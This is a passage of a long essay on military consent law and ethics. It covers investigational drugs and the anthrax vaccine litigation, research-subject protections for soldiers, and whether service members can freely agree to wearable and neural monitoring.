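| One military review board recommended asking for consent to the botulism vaccine, and another then approved its use without consent | The board must include at least three people from outside the federal government, and the defense secretary must receive its minutes |
| Many troops received little or no information | Everyone must receive a written information sheet before taking the drug, and the board must approve the sheet |
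| Medical staff did not record vaccine doses in permanent records | The defense secretary must certify that the military can track the drug from the supplier to each person |
| The Pentagon collected few reports of side effects | The Pentagon must follow up on both benefits and harms |
| Neither agency had to announce a waiver | The Pentagon must publish each waiver as soon as practicable, within the limits of secrecy rules |

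The secretary must also certify that letting people refuse could significantly endanger them, their comrades and the mission. Mendez had simply asserted this in 1990, but the new rule requires the secretary to document it for the operation in question.

These are real improvements, but most of the conditions are still promises by the Pentagon. Fifteen of the comments had warned that the Pentagon could not fulfil its responsibilities even under a better rule. The FDA had found that the officials who made promises in 1990 did not control the commanders who had to keep them, and a written certificate does not give officials that control. The executive order requires the Pentagon to keep commanders informed of their role, but states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

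Gillert (1999) reported the Pentagon's view for its own news service in *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs*. Maj. Gen. Robert Claypool, an Army doctor and senior health official, admitted that record-keeping in the Gulf "wasn't what it should have been". Defense leaders still said they would hand out the tablets again if the threat were imminent and nothing better were available. Claypool also explained why the Army had asked for consent to the tick-borne encephalitis vaccine in Bosnia. Troops there had insect repellent and netting, and the threat was not serious enough to make the vaccine compulsory, so commanders could accept refusals.

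The military could also avoid the new system if the FDA approved a drug for the intended use, because the law requires consent only for unapproved uses. In 1999 the FDA proposed to accept evidence from animals where testing a drug on people would be unethical, and in 2003 it approved the pyridostigmine tablets for use against soman on that basis. The military, which in 1990 had needed either a soldier's consent or a waiver, could now order soldiers to take the tablets for that purpose.

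### The anthrax vaccine

A lawsuit over the anthrax vaccine brought the question of approval before a court. The Pentagon began compulsory vaccination in 1998, and by 2005 more than 1.3 million people had received the vaccine, according to *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops*, from CIDRAP News at the University of Minnesota. Hundreds of troops refused because they worried about side effects, and the military punished some or forced them out. Six people sued in March 2003, including active-duty troops, National Guard members and civilian contractors. The contractors could lose their jobs for refusing, while the troops said they faced courts-martial, loss of pay and prison.

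The government had licensed the vaccine in 1970. The dispute was over whether the licence covered inhaled anthrax, the kind a weapon would spread, as well as anthrax caught through the skin. The main trial, in the 1950s, had followed 1,249 workers at four textile mills that processed goat hair. Of the 26 who caught anthrax, only five had inhaled it. None of those five had been vaccinated, but an expert panel considered five cases too few to show whether the vaccine prevented inhaled anthrax. The FDA published the panel's findings in 1985 as part of a proposed rule but did not act on the proposal for 18 years.

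A plan that the Army had sent the manufacturer in 1995 weakened the military's case. It proposed extending the licence and said that the vaccine was "not licensed for aerosol exposure" of the kind expected in biological warfare. The Pentagon replied in court that it had long read the licence as covering inhaled anthrax, and that a senior FDA official had written in 1997 that this reading was "not inconsistent" with the label.

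In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2003), Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first had to decide whether soldiers could bring the case at all. (He is not the Sullivan of Doe's case, who was the health secretary.) He accepted that they could not claim damages. Appeal courts disagreed about whether soldiers could ask a judge to stop the military from doing something, but his own circuit had not ruled it out. He thought the case would do little harm to discipline because the order had come from headquarters, not from a commander in battle. He also thought it would not disturb military uniformity, since nobody can see who has been vaccinated. The uniformity argument might not help Cole, because the whole platoon can see that the ring is missing.

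On December 22, 2003, Judge Sullivan barred the Pentagon from vaccinating service members against anthrax without their consent unless the president waived the consent requirement. He wrote that the United States should not use its soldiers as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs", according to CIDRAP News' *Judge orders DoD to stop requiring anthrax shots* (2003). Eight days later, after an 18-year delay, the FDA announced a final rule that the vaccine was safe and effective against anthrax however people caught it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the timing "arguably highly suspicious" in a January 2004 order, but Sullivan lifted the ban for everyone except the six plaintiffs.

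They challenged the new rule and won. On October 27, 2004, in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck it down and declared anthrax vaccination illegal without consent or a presidential waiver. He left the science to the FDA and ruled only on its procedure, finding that it had denied the public a proper chance to comment, according to CIDRAP News' *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers* (2004). The Pentagon suspended the programme. In April 2005 Sullivan allowed it to offer the vaccine to volunteers, according to Hibbitts' *Order on voluntary anthrax vaccinations for military* (2005).

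The ban was to last until the FDA classified the vaccine as safe and effective for its intended use, which it did on December 19, 2005. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the ban had ended by its own terms and nothing was left to decide. The court did not resolve whether the 1970 licence had ever covered inhaled anthrax. According to Howitt's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2011), the parties later settled the lawyers' fees and the case closed in 2008.

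The case showed that section 1107 has some force, since a judge used it to stop a programme that covered the whole military, and the president did not sign a waiver to restart it. But the result had little to do with the soldiers' circumstances. A private had a legal right to decline the vaccine in November 2005. A few months later, declining it could again be disobeying an order, only because the FDA had changed the vaccine's classification.

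Meanwhile, Congress had made waivers easier. A law that Congress passed before Sullivan's 2004 ruling, and that took effect the day after the ruling, removed two of the three grounds for a waiver and left only national security. It also deleted the duty to apply the FDA's criteria, which had applied only to the two removed grounds. The FDA had pointed out in 1999 that the statute set no criteria for the national security ground. Under Clinton's order, the president will consider the FDA's criteria for that ground too, but a later president can change an executive order without asking Congress. The president must still sign a waiver, but the statute now sets few requirements for what the president must find first.

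### COVID-19 and the option to refuse

The FDA can also authorise an unapproved product temporarily during an emergency. People offered one must normally be told that they may accept or refuse it. Section 1107a of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2003, lets the president waive this condition for the armed forces if complying with it is not in the interests of national security. If the president does so and there is no time to explain the product beforehand, the military may give people the information up to 30 days later, or give it to their next of kin if they have died. Congress had removed the same allowance for delay from section 1107 in 1998.

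The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, and the military made them optional for troops. President Biden did not waive the option to refuse, and the Pentagon waited for full approval before requiring vaccination. The FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine on August 23, 2021, and the next day Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered all service members to get vaccinated, promising to require only fully licensed vaccines.

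Some troops sued, arguing that the available doses were still labeled for emergency use. Others objected on religious grounds. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas barred the Navy from punishing Navy SEALs and other sailors who had sued, but in March the Supreme Court let the Navy consider their vaccination status when deciding whom to deploy. The military discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing vaccination.

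The courts never settled whether the order was lawful. Congress required the Pentagon to withdraw it, Austin did so in January 2023, and judges then dismissed many of the lawsuits as moot. By October 2023, only 43 of the people who had lost their careers had rejoined.

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the military to reinstate anyone it had discharged solely for refusing the vaccine, if they asked to return, with their former rank and full back pay. People who swore that they had left voluntarily to avoid the vaccine could also return without losing rank. A court would probably have given them far less after *Feres* and *Stanley*. But Trump's order came more than three years after the vaccine mandate, from a president who had campaigned against it, and soldiers who refuse something less politically prominent can hardly count on similar help. It also didn't limit the power Austin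 had used to order troops to take an approved vaccine.

### Drugs, but not software

These reforms settled who may waive a soldier's consent and what that person must put in writing, without making it easier for a private to refuse a sergeant. The rules have some value, since the Pentagon twice chose to wait for the FDA when it could have asked a president for a waiver. But the protection covers only unapproved drugs and products with an emergency authorisation, and monitoring software is usually neither.

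Section 1107 defines its scope by reference to drug law, so it does not cover a ring or an app. Section 1107a is a little wider because it applies to any "product" with an emergency authorisation, and the FDA can authorise medical devices that way. A wearable that detected infections during an epidemic might therefore come with an option to refuse, but a ring that scores fatigue would not unless the FDA had authorised it for an emergency.

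Where no such law applies, commanders can rely on their ordinary authority. According to the legal chapter of the RAND study on the Pentagon's GulfLINK site, command includes the power to tell soldiers what to wear, how to train and which medicines to take, even though Title 10 does not spell this out. An order to wear a sensor fits easily within that power. There appears to be no equivalent of section 1107 for monitoring software, and so no rule that the defense secretary must justify it to the president, that soldiers must first receive a sheet describing its risks, or that permission expires after a year.

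The Pentagon still may not spend money on experiments on people without their consent, which offers some protection, but Harris's 1991 reasoning could narrow it. If the Army introduced a new fatigue score for soldiers across a whole brigade and used the results to improve the software, it could argue, as the Pentagon did about the tablets, that its main purpose was to keep the troops safe and that collecting data did not make this research. That argument might fail, because the appeal court did not rule on the point and Harris's opinion does not bind other judges.

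Drug law also takes account of a change of use. The anthrax plaintiffs won because approval for one purpose did not automatically extend to another, even though the vaccine was the same. When an update lets Cole's sleep ring detect drinking, its purpose changes at least as much, but nobody has to ask for Cole's consent again.

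## How does research ethics protect people who answer to a superior?

Drug law does not cover Cole's sleep ring, but research rules do whenever someone is studying it. These rules treat rank as a threat to voluntary consent, and in the US military they bar the sergeant from the room while researchers ask for volunteers. The rules stop applying when the study ends, even if everyone keeps wearing the ring.

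### The researcher's duty

Most US federal agencies that run or fund research on people follow the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations. It normally requires researchers to get informed consent before they involve anyone. They may ask for consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider the decision and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence" (US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2019).

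This rule makes the person asking for consent responsible for limiting pressure. A researcher who recruits a platoon while its sergeant looks on could break the rule even if nobody has threatened anyone, so it covers cases that Nozick's account of coercion misses. But the rule only requires researchers to "minimize" pressure, which implies that some will remain, and in practice a review board decides how much is acceptable. According to HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs*, researchers don't need consent if the study is exempt from the regulations, or if the board finds and documents that it can waive consent.

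The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Burger King could probably test its voice assistant on its own staff without meeting any of these requirements.

### Keeping rank out of the room

The Defense Department adds its own rules in Instruction 3216.02, which protect troops and the department's civilian staff and contractors. Michigan State University's guide for researchers, *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, restates them and dates the current version July 25, 2025.

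The most important rule bars supervisors, officers and others in the chain of command from influencing their subordinates' decisions about joining a study and from attending their subordinates' recruitment or consent sessions. A soldier may agree simply because the sergeant is watching, even if the sergeant says nothing. Superiors who want to take part can go to a separate session, which also stops them from setting an example by signing first.

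Duke University Health System's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) applies the ban only to research involving more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of everyday life. This matters for monitoring because a board might well consider a ring that measures pulse to be minimal risk. Michigan State's version has no such limit. It also states that boards may not count the dangers of a soldier's job as part of everyday life, so researchers can't argue that a drug is safe enough for soldiers because they already face gunfire.

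Another safeguard covers group recruitment, where everyone can see who volunteers. If the study involves more than minimal risk, the review board must appoint an ombudsperson, an impartial advocate with no part in the research. The ombudsperson attends the session, checks that the presenters follow the approved script and explain that taking part is voluntary, and should be available to hear soldiers' concerns. If the board judges the ring to be minimal risk, it need not appoint one, even when the researchers recruit a whole platoon together.

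The department also bars researchers from paying service members for taking part while on duty, with a few exceptions. This removes the excessive rewards that worried the Belmont commission, though the ban rests on federal employment law and may be meant as much to avoid paying people twice. Heward and Li report in *Ethical considerations in qualitative health/psychology research with military populations* that serving personnel in Australia cannot accept payment either, because they count as on duty at all times. Wertheimer, who thought payment never coerces, would presumably see little point in such bans. They may even make consent harder to interpret, because without money the main reasons left for taking part include duty and the wish to please, which rank affects most.

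Soldiers may also fear for their careers. The consent form must warn them if the study could affect their fitness for duty, including through a data breach, or could lead them to lose a security clearance. If it could affect their fitness, the form must also tell them to ask their command for guidance before taking part. That makes sense for a pilot considering a drug trial, since the commander needs to know who can fly. But a soldier who follows the advice tells a superior about the study and probably also reveals whether they will take part. The researchers also need the command's approval to run the study, so soldiers may reasonably conclude that the commander favours it.

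Military rules are stricter than civilian ones about who can waive consent. A civilian board can sometimes waive it, but in Defense Department research a board cannot do so for an "experimental subject", meaning someone to whom researchers do something mainly to measure its effect. The department's research-protection office can, but only to develop a medical product that the department needs and that may directly benefit that person. A ring that scores fatigue for convoy planning would probably not qualify for this waiver.

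However, people are not experimental subjects if researchers only collect their data, and a board can waive consent for them. Suppose Cole has worn the ring for eight months on the sergeant's orders, and researchers want to use the stored readings to train a better fatigue score. They do nothing to Cole, so a board might let them use the readings without Cole's consent.

Britain's armed forces appoint an independent medical officer to look after participants' health, safety and wellbeing during a study, according to *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022). Unlike the American ombudsperson, who mainly helps people while they are deciding whether to take part, the medical officer helps them after they have agreed. Nathan Schnurman needed a medical officer more than an ombudsperson, because he could appeal only to a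 corpsman when he wanted to leave the mustard gas test.

### How the rules treat prisoners

The US rules for research on prisoners show how much further protection could go. A board that reviews these studies must have a prisoner representative present and may not use the faster review procedure. The rules allow only certain kinds of research, most of them connected with prison or prisoners' health. Duke notes that the Defense Department also allows studies of how common a disease is or what causes it, if they are no more than an inconvenience to the prisoner. The review board needs assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part, and the researchers must tell prisoners this in advance.

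These rules can apply to a soldier too. If Cole went to a military prison during a sleep study, the researchers would have to stop all contact and stop collecting identifiable data, unless the board's chair decided that staying in the study was in Cole's best interest. The full board would then review the study again with a prisoner representative, and the department's research-protection office would have to agree. The Defense Department bans all research on prisoners of war and detainees, though doctors may offer them some unapproved treatments, with their consent, if the department's own personnel could receive the same ones.

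The soldiers' rules mostly govern how researchers ask for consent, while the prisoners' rules also limit what researchers may study and give someone who understands prisoners' position a say in approving it. The parole rule is the most relevant to Cole. A similar rule for soldiers would keep promotion boards from considering who had joined a study, which banning the sergeant from a recruitment session can't do.

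### Are soldiers a vulnerable group?

The federal regulations have separate parts for prisoners, children and pregnant women, but not for soldiers. McManus and colleagues (2007) and the law professor Efthimios Parasidis (2016) favour extra protection for military research subjects. Moreno and colleagues reject the view that soldiers are as vulnerable as minors, prisoners or the economically disadvantaged, which they attribute to McManus and colleagues and Parasidis, among others.

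They argue that service members have sound judgment and that nothing about military service in itself makes people incapable of an informed choice. They acknowledge the pressures of rank, fear of offending superiors and peer pressure, and they describe the safeguards against them without calling for their repeal. But they object that researchers sometimes overcompensate for soldiers' supposed vulnerability and neglect to tell them what the research is for. One Army consent form from 2019, for a study of drugs against fatigue, stated only that volunteers would contribute to knowledge about using the drugs in a military setting. It didn't describe the military benefit, which soldiers would need to know to weigh it against their personal risk.

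The best reply is that people with sound judgment can still need extra protection. Most adult prisoners can also understand a consent form and weigh its risks, yet hardly anyone thinks that makes the parole rule unnecessary. The rule exists because prisoners are confined and other people decide when they are released.

Moreno and colleagues could answer that the two positions still differ a great deal. Soldiers in a volunteer force chose to join, they can build a career, and the army has reason to want them to think for themselves. Moreno and colleagues also hold that soldiers may accept considerable personal risk if the benefit to their country is large enough, and that researchers should respect this. The US Air Force funded their work and has an interest in recruiting soldiers for research, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

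Heward and Li see the same willingness as a reason for caution. Heward, a psychologist who spent more than a decade treating Australian military personnel, interviewed volunteers for a doctoral study. They gave reasons like "It's my duty to help advance our understanding", which closely matched the official values on flags along the local base's main road. Heward first took these answers as evidence of free choice, but came to think that personal belief and military training were nearly impossible to tell apart.

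Heward and Li accept that the volunteers were sincere. They want researchers to stop treating an appeal to duty as proof that nobody applied pressure. That is a fair warning, but it can't be a general test of consent. Nurses and teachers also learn their values partly at work, and we don't usually discount their decisions for that reason.

Their direct evidence of voluntold participation is more limited. Heward saw the chain of command nominate people for officially voluntary courses in mental health and suicide first aid, and the nominees understood that declining could affect how others saw their commitment. This account comes from one clinician and concerns training rather than research. Still, soldiers used to such nominations would plausibly hear a researcher's invitation in the same way.

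Heward and Li conclude that adapting civilian rules is not enough. They criticise an earlier proposal that military research should follow principles of proportionality, paternalism and fairness. They argue that proportionality could justify exposing soldiers to more risk whenever a study helps the mission, and that paternalism relies on commanders who usually put the mission first. They would replace individual autonomy with "situated agency", meaning that people can choose meaningfully within an institution, but only if researchers make room for doubt and refusal.

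Their practical proposals are less radical than this suggests, and a civilian board could adopt most of them tomorrow:

- Researchers would first ask only for permission to make contact, and ask separately about taking part.
- Soldiers would then have at least 48 to 72 hours to decide.
- An outside organisation could do the recruiting.
- Researchers could sometimes accept spoken consent.

A signed consent form usually protects the person who signs it, but in an army it may be the only record linking a soldier to a study of, say, suicidal thoughts. The forms also show who agreed, so anyone who knows the platoon can work out who did not.

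These protections can also keep soldiers out of research. Heward applied for ethics approval in May 2023 and received it in November 2024, but still could not recruit serving personnel because the institutions had not finished their legal agreements. Veterans could take part because they were civilians. Heward also worried that the Australian military would supply a list of people to interview. A procedure meant to protect soldiers would then have let the military decide who spoke.

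The word "vulnerable" makes the two sides' disagreement look larger than it is. Moreno and colleagues are right that researchers should not treat soldiers as people who can't judge for themselves. But competent adults can still need protection from someone who controls their career, and in this respect the comparison with prisoners is a good one.

### Do the safeguards work?

Keeping the sergeant out of recruitment may protect soldiers more than telling them they can refuse. In the phone experiments, telling people how to refuse made them feel freer but did not clearly change how many handed over their phones. An ombudsperson who checks that presenters say "voluntary" may therefore have only a small effect. The medical students who were asked to join a trial felt it mattered that the director of their rotation had stayed out of recruitment. This evidence is indirect, because neither group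 consisted of soldiers and the students were reporting how they felt.

Very few refusals, as in the study of British soldiers' dietary supplements, could mean either that the safeguards failed or that nobody minded, so counting refusals won't show whether safeguards work. A better test would assign safeguards at random. For example, half the platoons might have to sign up on the day, while the others had 72 hours and could reply privately. If many more people declined in the second group, some of the agreement in the first was probably due to pressure. Heward and Li say their own proposals still need testing, and this kind of experiment would cost little.

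### Where research stops

These protections apply only if someone classifies the activity as research. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Test Activity Involving Human Participants* (2020) defines research largely by its purpose. The Pentagon did the same in 1990 when it argued that giving troops unapproved drugs was treatment rather than research.

Michigan State lists activities that the Defense Department does not count as research on people. They include work done solely to prevent injury and disease under the department's health protection programmes, operational testing of equipment, and compliance checks such as drug tests, safety reviews and network monitoring. The list also includes evaluations of the department's own programmes if only the officials responsible will use the results. Monitoring people with a fatigue sensor could fit almost any of these descriptions.

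The Air Force laboratory also distinguishes the subjects of a study from people who help test a device. Someone who reports whether a headset is comfortable is a "participant", because the laboratory is testing the headset. Participants must still consent and be at least 18, but the test doesn't need the review board's approval. A fatigue sensor is harder to classify because, although its battery can be tested like any other device's, checking its score requires studying the person wearing it.

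There is some protection against labeling a test as something other than research for convenience. At the laboratory, only approved review board staff can officially decide whether a test is research on people. For studies that the Defense Department itself conducts, only its designated officials can decide. But these officials work for the department, and someone has to bring the question to them.

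The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (January 2024) added a section on AI to the Air Force's version of the instruction. Its additions apply only to research on people and to genetic research, so they do not cover the everyday use of an AI system.

### From trial to standard issue

Suppose the Army wants to know whether the ring's fatigue score predicts mistakes on night drives. Researchers ask 300 soldiers in Cole's brigade to wear the ring for six weeks and take a driving test. Because this is research, a board reviews the plan, the sergeants stay away from the sessions, and the researchers explain who will see the data. Cole and 79 others decline, nobody tells the sergeants who declined, and the study goes ahead with the 220 volunteers.

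The score works fairly well, so the Army tries the rings in a large field exercise, which it calls an operational test, to see whether they survive mud and whether officers find the scores useful. Every soldier in the battalion wears one, including Cole, who said no a year earlier.

After the exercise, the Army issues the rings to the whole brigade to prevent road accidents. Analysts keep comparing scores with crashes, but only the officials who run the programme see the results, so this is programme evaluation, not research.

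| Protection | During the study | After routine issue |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Cole can decline | Cole can receive an order to wear the ring |
| Review | A board must approve the plan | The Army decides |
| Superiors | Sergeants may not influence the choice or attend recruitment | The sergeant hands out the rings |
| Information | The consent form describes the risks, including any to a soldier's clearance | The unit decides how much to explain |
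| Leaving | Cole can stop at any time | Taking the ring off may be disobedience |
| Data | Researchers use the scores as the approved plan allows | The sergeant sees a score every morning |
| Problems | Researchers must report unexpected harm to the board and the Pentagon | The research rules no longer require a report |

Some protection remains, such as privacy law and the limits on lawful orders, but none of it gives Cole a way to say no.

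There is a reasonable case for drawing the line here. Research exposes people to uncertain risks so that others can learn something, and by the time the whole brigade gets the rings, the study has removed some of the uncertainty. An army also can't ask for consent every time it replaces a boot or a radio, because one soldier's refusal could then leave a convoy without working radios.

But the study examined the risk that the ring was inaccurate, which never worried Cole. Cole didn't want the sergeant to know what happened at night, and the study made that unlikely because the sergeant didn't see the scores. The most serious risk to privacy begins when the ring becomes routine issue, which is also when the study's protections end. Boots and radios don't raise this problem because they don't report on the person using them.

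The safeguards also leave a gap in the evidence. The 80 soldiers who declined may have included many who sleep badly, take medication or keep unusual hours. If so, the researchers tested the score mostly on people it was likely to suit, and the Army then applied it to everyone else. Stronger protection of the right to refuse can make this problem larger. This is a reason to check the score again when the rings reach people who had turned them down, not a reason to weaken the right.

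## Can a soldier freely agree to be monitored?

Cole's brigade, where a study of sleep rings ends in an order to wear one, is fictional, but the US armed forces have spent years testing similar devices and are now working out how to use them across the force. In May 2026 the Pentagon issued two memos on "Warfighter Performance Optimization", a plan that relies on human performance data from all the services, according to Army Times' *Pentagon demands human performance data from services in fitness overhaul* (2026). By September the Army was trying out apps and dashboards for its fitness programme, and its leaders were still deciding which data to show soldiers and which to show their superiors. Seck's *Army leaders wary of 'data fatigue' as fitness management system rolls out* (2026) reports that the leaders worried about overwhelming people with numbers. A soldier like Cole would probably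 worry more about who sees the numbers and what happens to people who decline.

### Who sees the data

The Army planned to start a trial with trainees in Georgia in 2024 and extend it to basic training in South Carolina in 2025, according to Army Times' *Army fitness plan cuts injuries and drug use, boosts mental health* (2024). Each trainee would get a smartwatch or fitness tracker, a chest strap and a sleep ring. Army Times' *These are the new pieces of wearable tech coming to the Army* (2023) adds that instructors would follow soldiers and small units on tablets, and that the Army would aggregate individual data to protect privacy. The Army could do both only if it aggregated the data for people above the instructors, but trainees would probably most like to keep their sleep records from the instructors themselves.

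According to the U.S. Army's *MOMRP, Army War College team up for wearables pilot*, the Army War College, which prepares officers for senior posts, by contrast let more than 200 colonels and lieutenant colonels choose whether to join its pilot. Those who opted in received watches and rings and followed their own readings on an app. Officers this senior can refuse a research team much more easily than recruits can refuse a drill instructor.

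The Department of Defense's 2023 report to Congress, *Use of Fitness Wearables to Measure and Promote Readiness*, describes many more programmes. In one, a patch sends squad leaders heat-stress readings for everyone wearing it. In another, the Space Force plans to use fitness watches as an alternative to the annual fitness test. The watch programme would collect data only on aerobic fitness and deliberate exercise, so a commander would learn little about how anyone spends their nights. If people who decline the watch take the old test, refusing leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the programme, and the watch is an offer in Nozick's sense.

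A Navy study in the same report shows how easily the purpose of monitoring can change. The Navy enrolled more than 1,000 sailors and Marines on warships in 2021, partly because infections spread quickly in close quarters. Very early on, the commands made clear that they cared most about the sleep and fatigue data, and the researchers shifted their focus to match. The wearables already recorded sleep, so the researchers could presumably do this without giving participants new devices. The purpose of Cole's ring changed in a similar way when it began to estimate drinking, although the Navy's change was more benign and took place within a research programme.

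The armed forces are also collecting data on the brain. By October 2026, 97% of US soldiers had completed a cognitive assessment, which medical staff use to spot changes over a soldier's career (Wentling, 2026, *97% of US soldiers complete brain health assessment*). The Air Force has a $1.2 million project with Neurable, a startup that makes headphones with electrodes. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that the project will put electrodes into headgear such as noise protectors and helmets, identify brain activity associated with good and poor performance, and alert wearers when their brain activity changes.

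For now this is research, and an Air Force scientist told Sternstein that participants are fully informed and that the laboratory anonymises their data. Neurable says its feedback is meant to inform the wearer. But Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist who works with a group campaigning for legal protection of brain data, warned that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains can't reach the desired state. If the headsets became standard equipment, superiors could probably do this even if the company never intended it.

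Predicting mental illness may be the most sensitive use. The Pentagon's report describes software for special operations forces that would automatically recommend people for psychological support after deployment. *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* (2025), by de Vries, van der Wal and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO, describes a model that predicts probable post-traumatic stress disorder from psychological tests, blood values and genetic information. Such military models do not yet use data from wearables, but civilian researchers have already linked data from fitness trackers and phones to stress and depression.

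In this case a soldier can lose more by agreeing than by refusing. In *AIDD, Autonomy, and Military Ethics*, the philosopher Sally Scholz points out that the military asks about mental health treatment when it decides on security clearances. Scholz expects many service members to avoid AI that detects depression because they fear stigma and damage to their careers, so many who need help would not get it. An officer who strongly recommends heat sensors in a 2025 thesis similarly warns that they could stigmatise soldiers who cope badly with heat and discourage them from reporting symptoms, according to *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Considerations of New Technology and Ethical Autonomy*, a reading list from the Joint Special Operations University.

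### What researchers have asked soldiers

There is little research on whether soldiers feel free to refuse monitoring. Bovens, van Baarle and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical dimension of personal health monitoring in the armed forces*, screened 9,071 references and found only 19 articles on the ethics of health monitoring that were relevant to the military. Eleven were American, and only eight reported original research. They conclude that the literature mostly presents the benefits of monitoring, with little critical discussion of its moral drawbacks. The values most often at stake were privacy, security, trust and autonomy.

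Even an article that favours a voluntary programme may do so for reasons that have little to do with soldiers' freedom. One of the 19, a 2020 American article on using wearables to detect COVID-19, suggested that a voluntary programme might be "a more politically expedient course of action" than a compulsory one.

In a study in the Dutch armed forces, Bovens and others interviewed twelve people, including army reservists, developers and policy advisers, about a form of health monitoring used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ethical issues raised in the study included hierarchy, voluntariness, informed consent and conflicts of interest. Twelve interviews can show that rank matters to people involved in monitoring, but not how many soldiers joined because they felt unable to refuse, particularly since some interviewees were building the system or advising on it.

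### Consent without penalty

Speaking for himself in a January 2026 interview with Sternstein, James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, said that any use of neural data requires "ongoing, active informed consent", so that serving and retired personnel can opt in or out without penalty. He also wanted them to receive updates about harmful effects and to know whether they would get continuing care if something went wrong. He warned that enforced use could become a basis for controlling behaviour.

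This standard would solve several of Cole's problems. Cole's agreement to a sleep score would not cover a later estimate of drinking, and continuing to wear the ring would not count as consent. Scholz similarly argues for asking people to opt in at regular intervals, but notes that they may tire of the repeated question and stop paying attention.

"Without penalty" is the hardest part to achieve, as Giordano's later work illustrates. In *Beyond Cognitive Screening* (August 2026), he proposed that the military record a detailed baseline for every service member entering operational training, including brain scans, electrical recordings and genetic data, and then monitor people throughout their careers, partly with wearables. He insisted that the data must not be used for discrimination, career limitation or unwarranted surveillance, but he also suggested that the baselines could help tailor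 training and "occupational assignment". He called for policy on informed consent "where appropriate", which is weaker than what he asked for in January.

If brain data help decide who gets which job, people with unsuitable results will lose some jobs, and people who refuse will compete without a profile against others who have one. Some disadvantages of refusing are unavoidable. Giordano hopes that baseline brain data will help veterans prove that their service injured their brains, and a soldier without a baseline would find that harder. Nobody imposes that disadvantage as a punishment, but the institution could choose to ignore a missing profile when it assigns jobs.

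The military's testosterone programme, in which a compulsory test comes before an optional treatment, has a similar problem. Allison Whelan argues in an article for the Petrie-Flom Center that fitness tests add to the pressure. Physical performance already affects promotions, assignments and reputation, so a soldier who declines the treatment may wonder whether a comrade who accepted it will do better in the next fitness test.

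Competition alone can't make a choice involuntary, since any soldier who trains hard puts some pressure on the others. With testosterone, though, soldiers also face pressure from the defense secretary, who has publicly promoted it. Brain headsets would create the same kind of pressure if they improved performance and commanders praised the people who used them.

Whelan also doubts that young troops will weigh the risks well. Troops under 30 can ask for the test, and the treatment can reduce fertility, sometimes permanently. An 18-year-old may give that distant risk too little weight against an immediate gain in performance. Monitoring also has delayed risks, and a private who agrees to share sleep data today is unlikely to consider how the data might affect a security clearance interview in ten years.

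### Why commanders want the data

Commanders can reply that some soldiers will die if nobody is watching. De Vries and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that used heart rate and movement to predict exertional heat stroke 33 to 69 minutes before the person collapsed. That is much earlier than Army scientists have suggested for their own sensors, and enough time to take someone off a march. At the US special operations diving school, instructors and students wear devices that track students' sleep and activity, and the military is developing a system to help staff anticipate emergencies in the water. In both settings the person in danger may be the last to notice, and someone who is already confused can't make a sensible decision about sharing the data.

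Others may depend on a soldier, as a night convoy depends on its drivers, so one soldier's privacy can make other people less safe. Monitoring data can also protect soldiers from their own leaders. The Department of Defense reports that when leaders first used data from wearables, they changed schedules in training and on deployment and gave people more time to rest.

The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the data are and who needs them. The Pentagon concedes in its report that evidence of how well wearable sensors work is limited, and de Vries and colleagues judge that research can't yet support accurate assessments of health and readiness in a military setting. The argument is therefore much stronger for a heat alarm that researchers have tested than for a general readiness score.

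A diving instructor needs to know within seconds which student is in trouble, but a battalion commander planning next month's exercises needs to know only whether the battalion is tired. De Vries and colleagues mostly describe commanders using data about whole units. An average would be enough for that purpose, provided the unit is large. In a squad of nine, a sergeant can learn a good deal from the average about the one soldier who stayed out late.

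A commander who sees a warning from a monitoring device is not obliged to act on it. Bovens and colleagues imagine a soldier who is under orders to keep watching a target when the device shows that the soldier is exhausted. The commander may have good reason to leave that soldier in place, so the soldier gives up some privacy and may still get no rest.

Immediate danger is a strong argument for monitoring, but it supports an order better than a request. A commander who cannot safely accept a refusal has no reason to ask permission, and soldiers who are asked may think they have a choice when they don't. American military courts have dealt with this confusion in cases about email and urine samples.

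### The banner on the screen

Anyone who logs on to a US military computer sees a notice about monitoring. An earlier version, which a judge quoted in a 2006 case, stated that using the system "constitutes consent to monitoring of this system." The Pentagon ordered a new banner for all its systems in late 2007. The official announcement, *New log-in notice to clarify computer use issues* (Miles, 2007), explained that people who use the computer recognise and consent to the monitoring of their emails.

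In practice, people who click through the log-on banner are acknowledging the monitoring rather than freely agreeing to it, since most of them have to log on to do their work. Military courts have not treated the click as full consent, but they have not treated it as meaningless either.

In *U.S. v. Long* (2006), the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces considered emails in which a Marine lance corporal had asked friends for advice about hiding her drug use. Investigators had obtained them from the network administrator without a warrant. Long's account had a password that even the administrator didn't know. The government argued that passwords protect the military's systems rather than users' privacy, and that nobody who had seen the log-on banner could think their email was private.

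The court disagreed and held that Long had a reasonable expectation of privacy (REP) against everyone except the system administrator, according to *Military high court finds a REP in e-mail in government computer*. The lower court had reasoned that the banner may have limited her privacy "with regard to non-law enforcement monitoring", but investigators had taken these emails as evidence of a crime, according to The Register's *Employee privacy versus employer policy* (2006). Judge Crawford dissented in *United States v. Long* because he thought the banner settled the matter: Long had consented to monitoring by using the computer.

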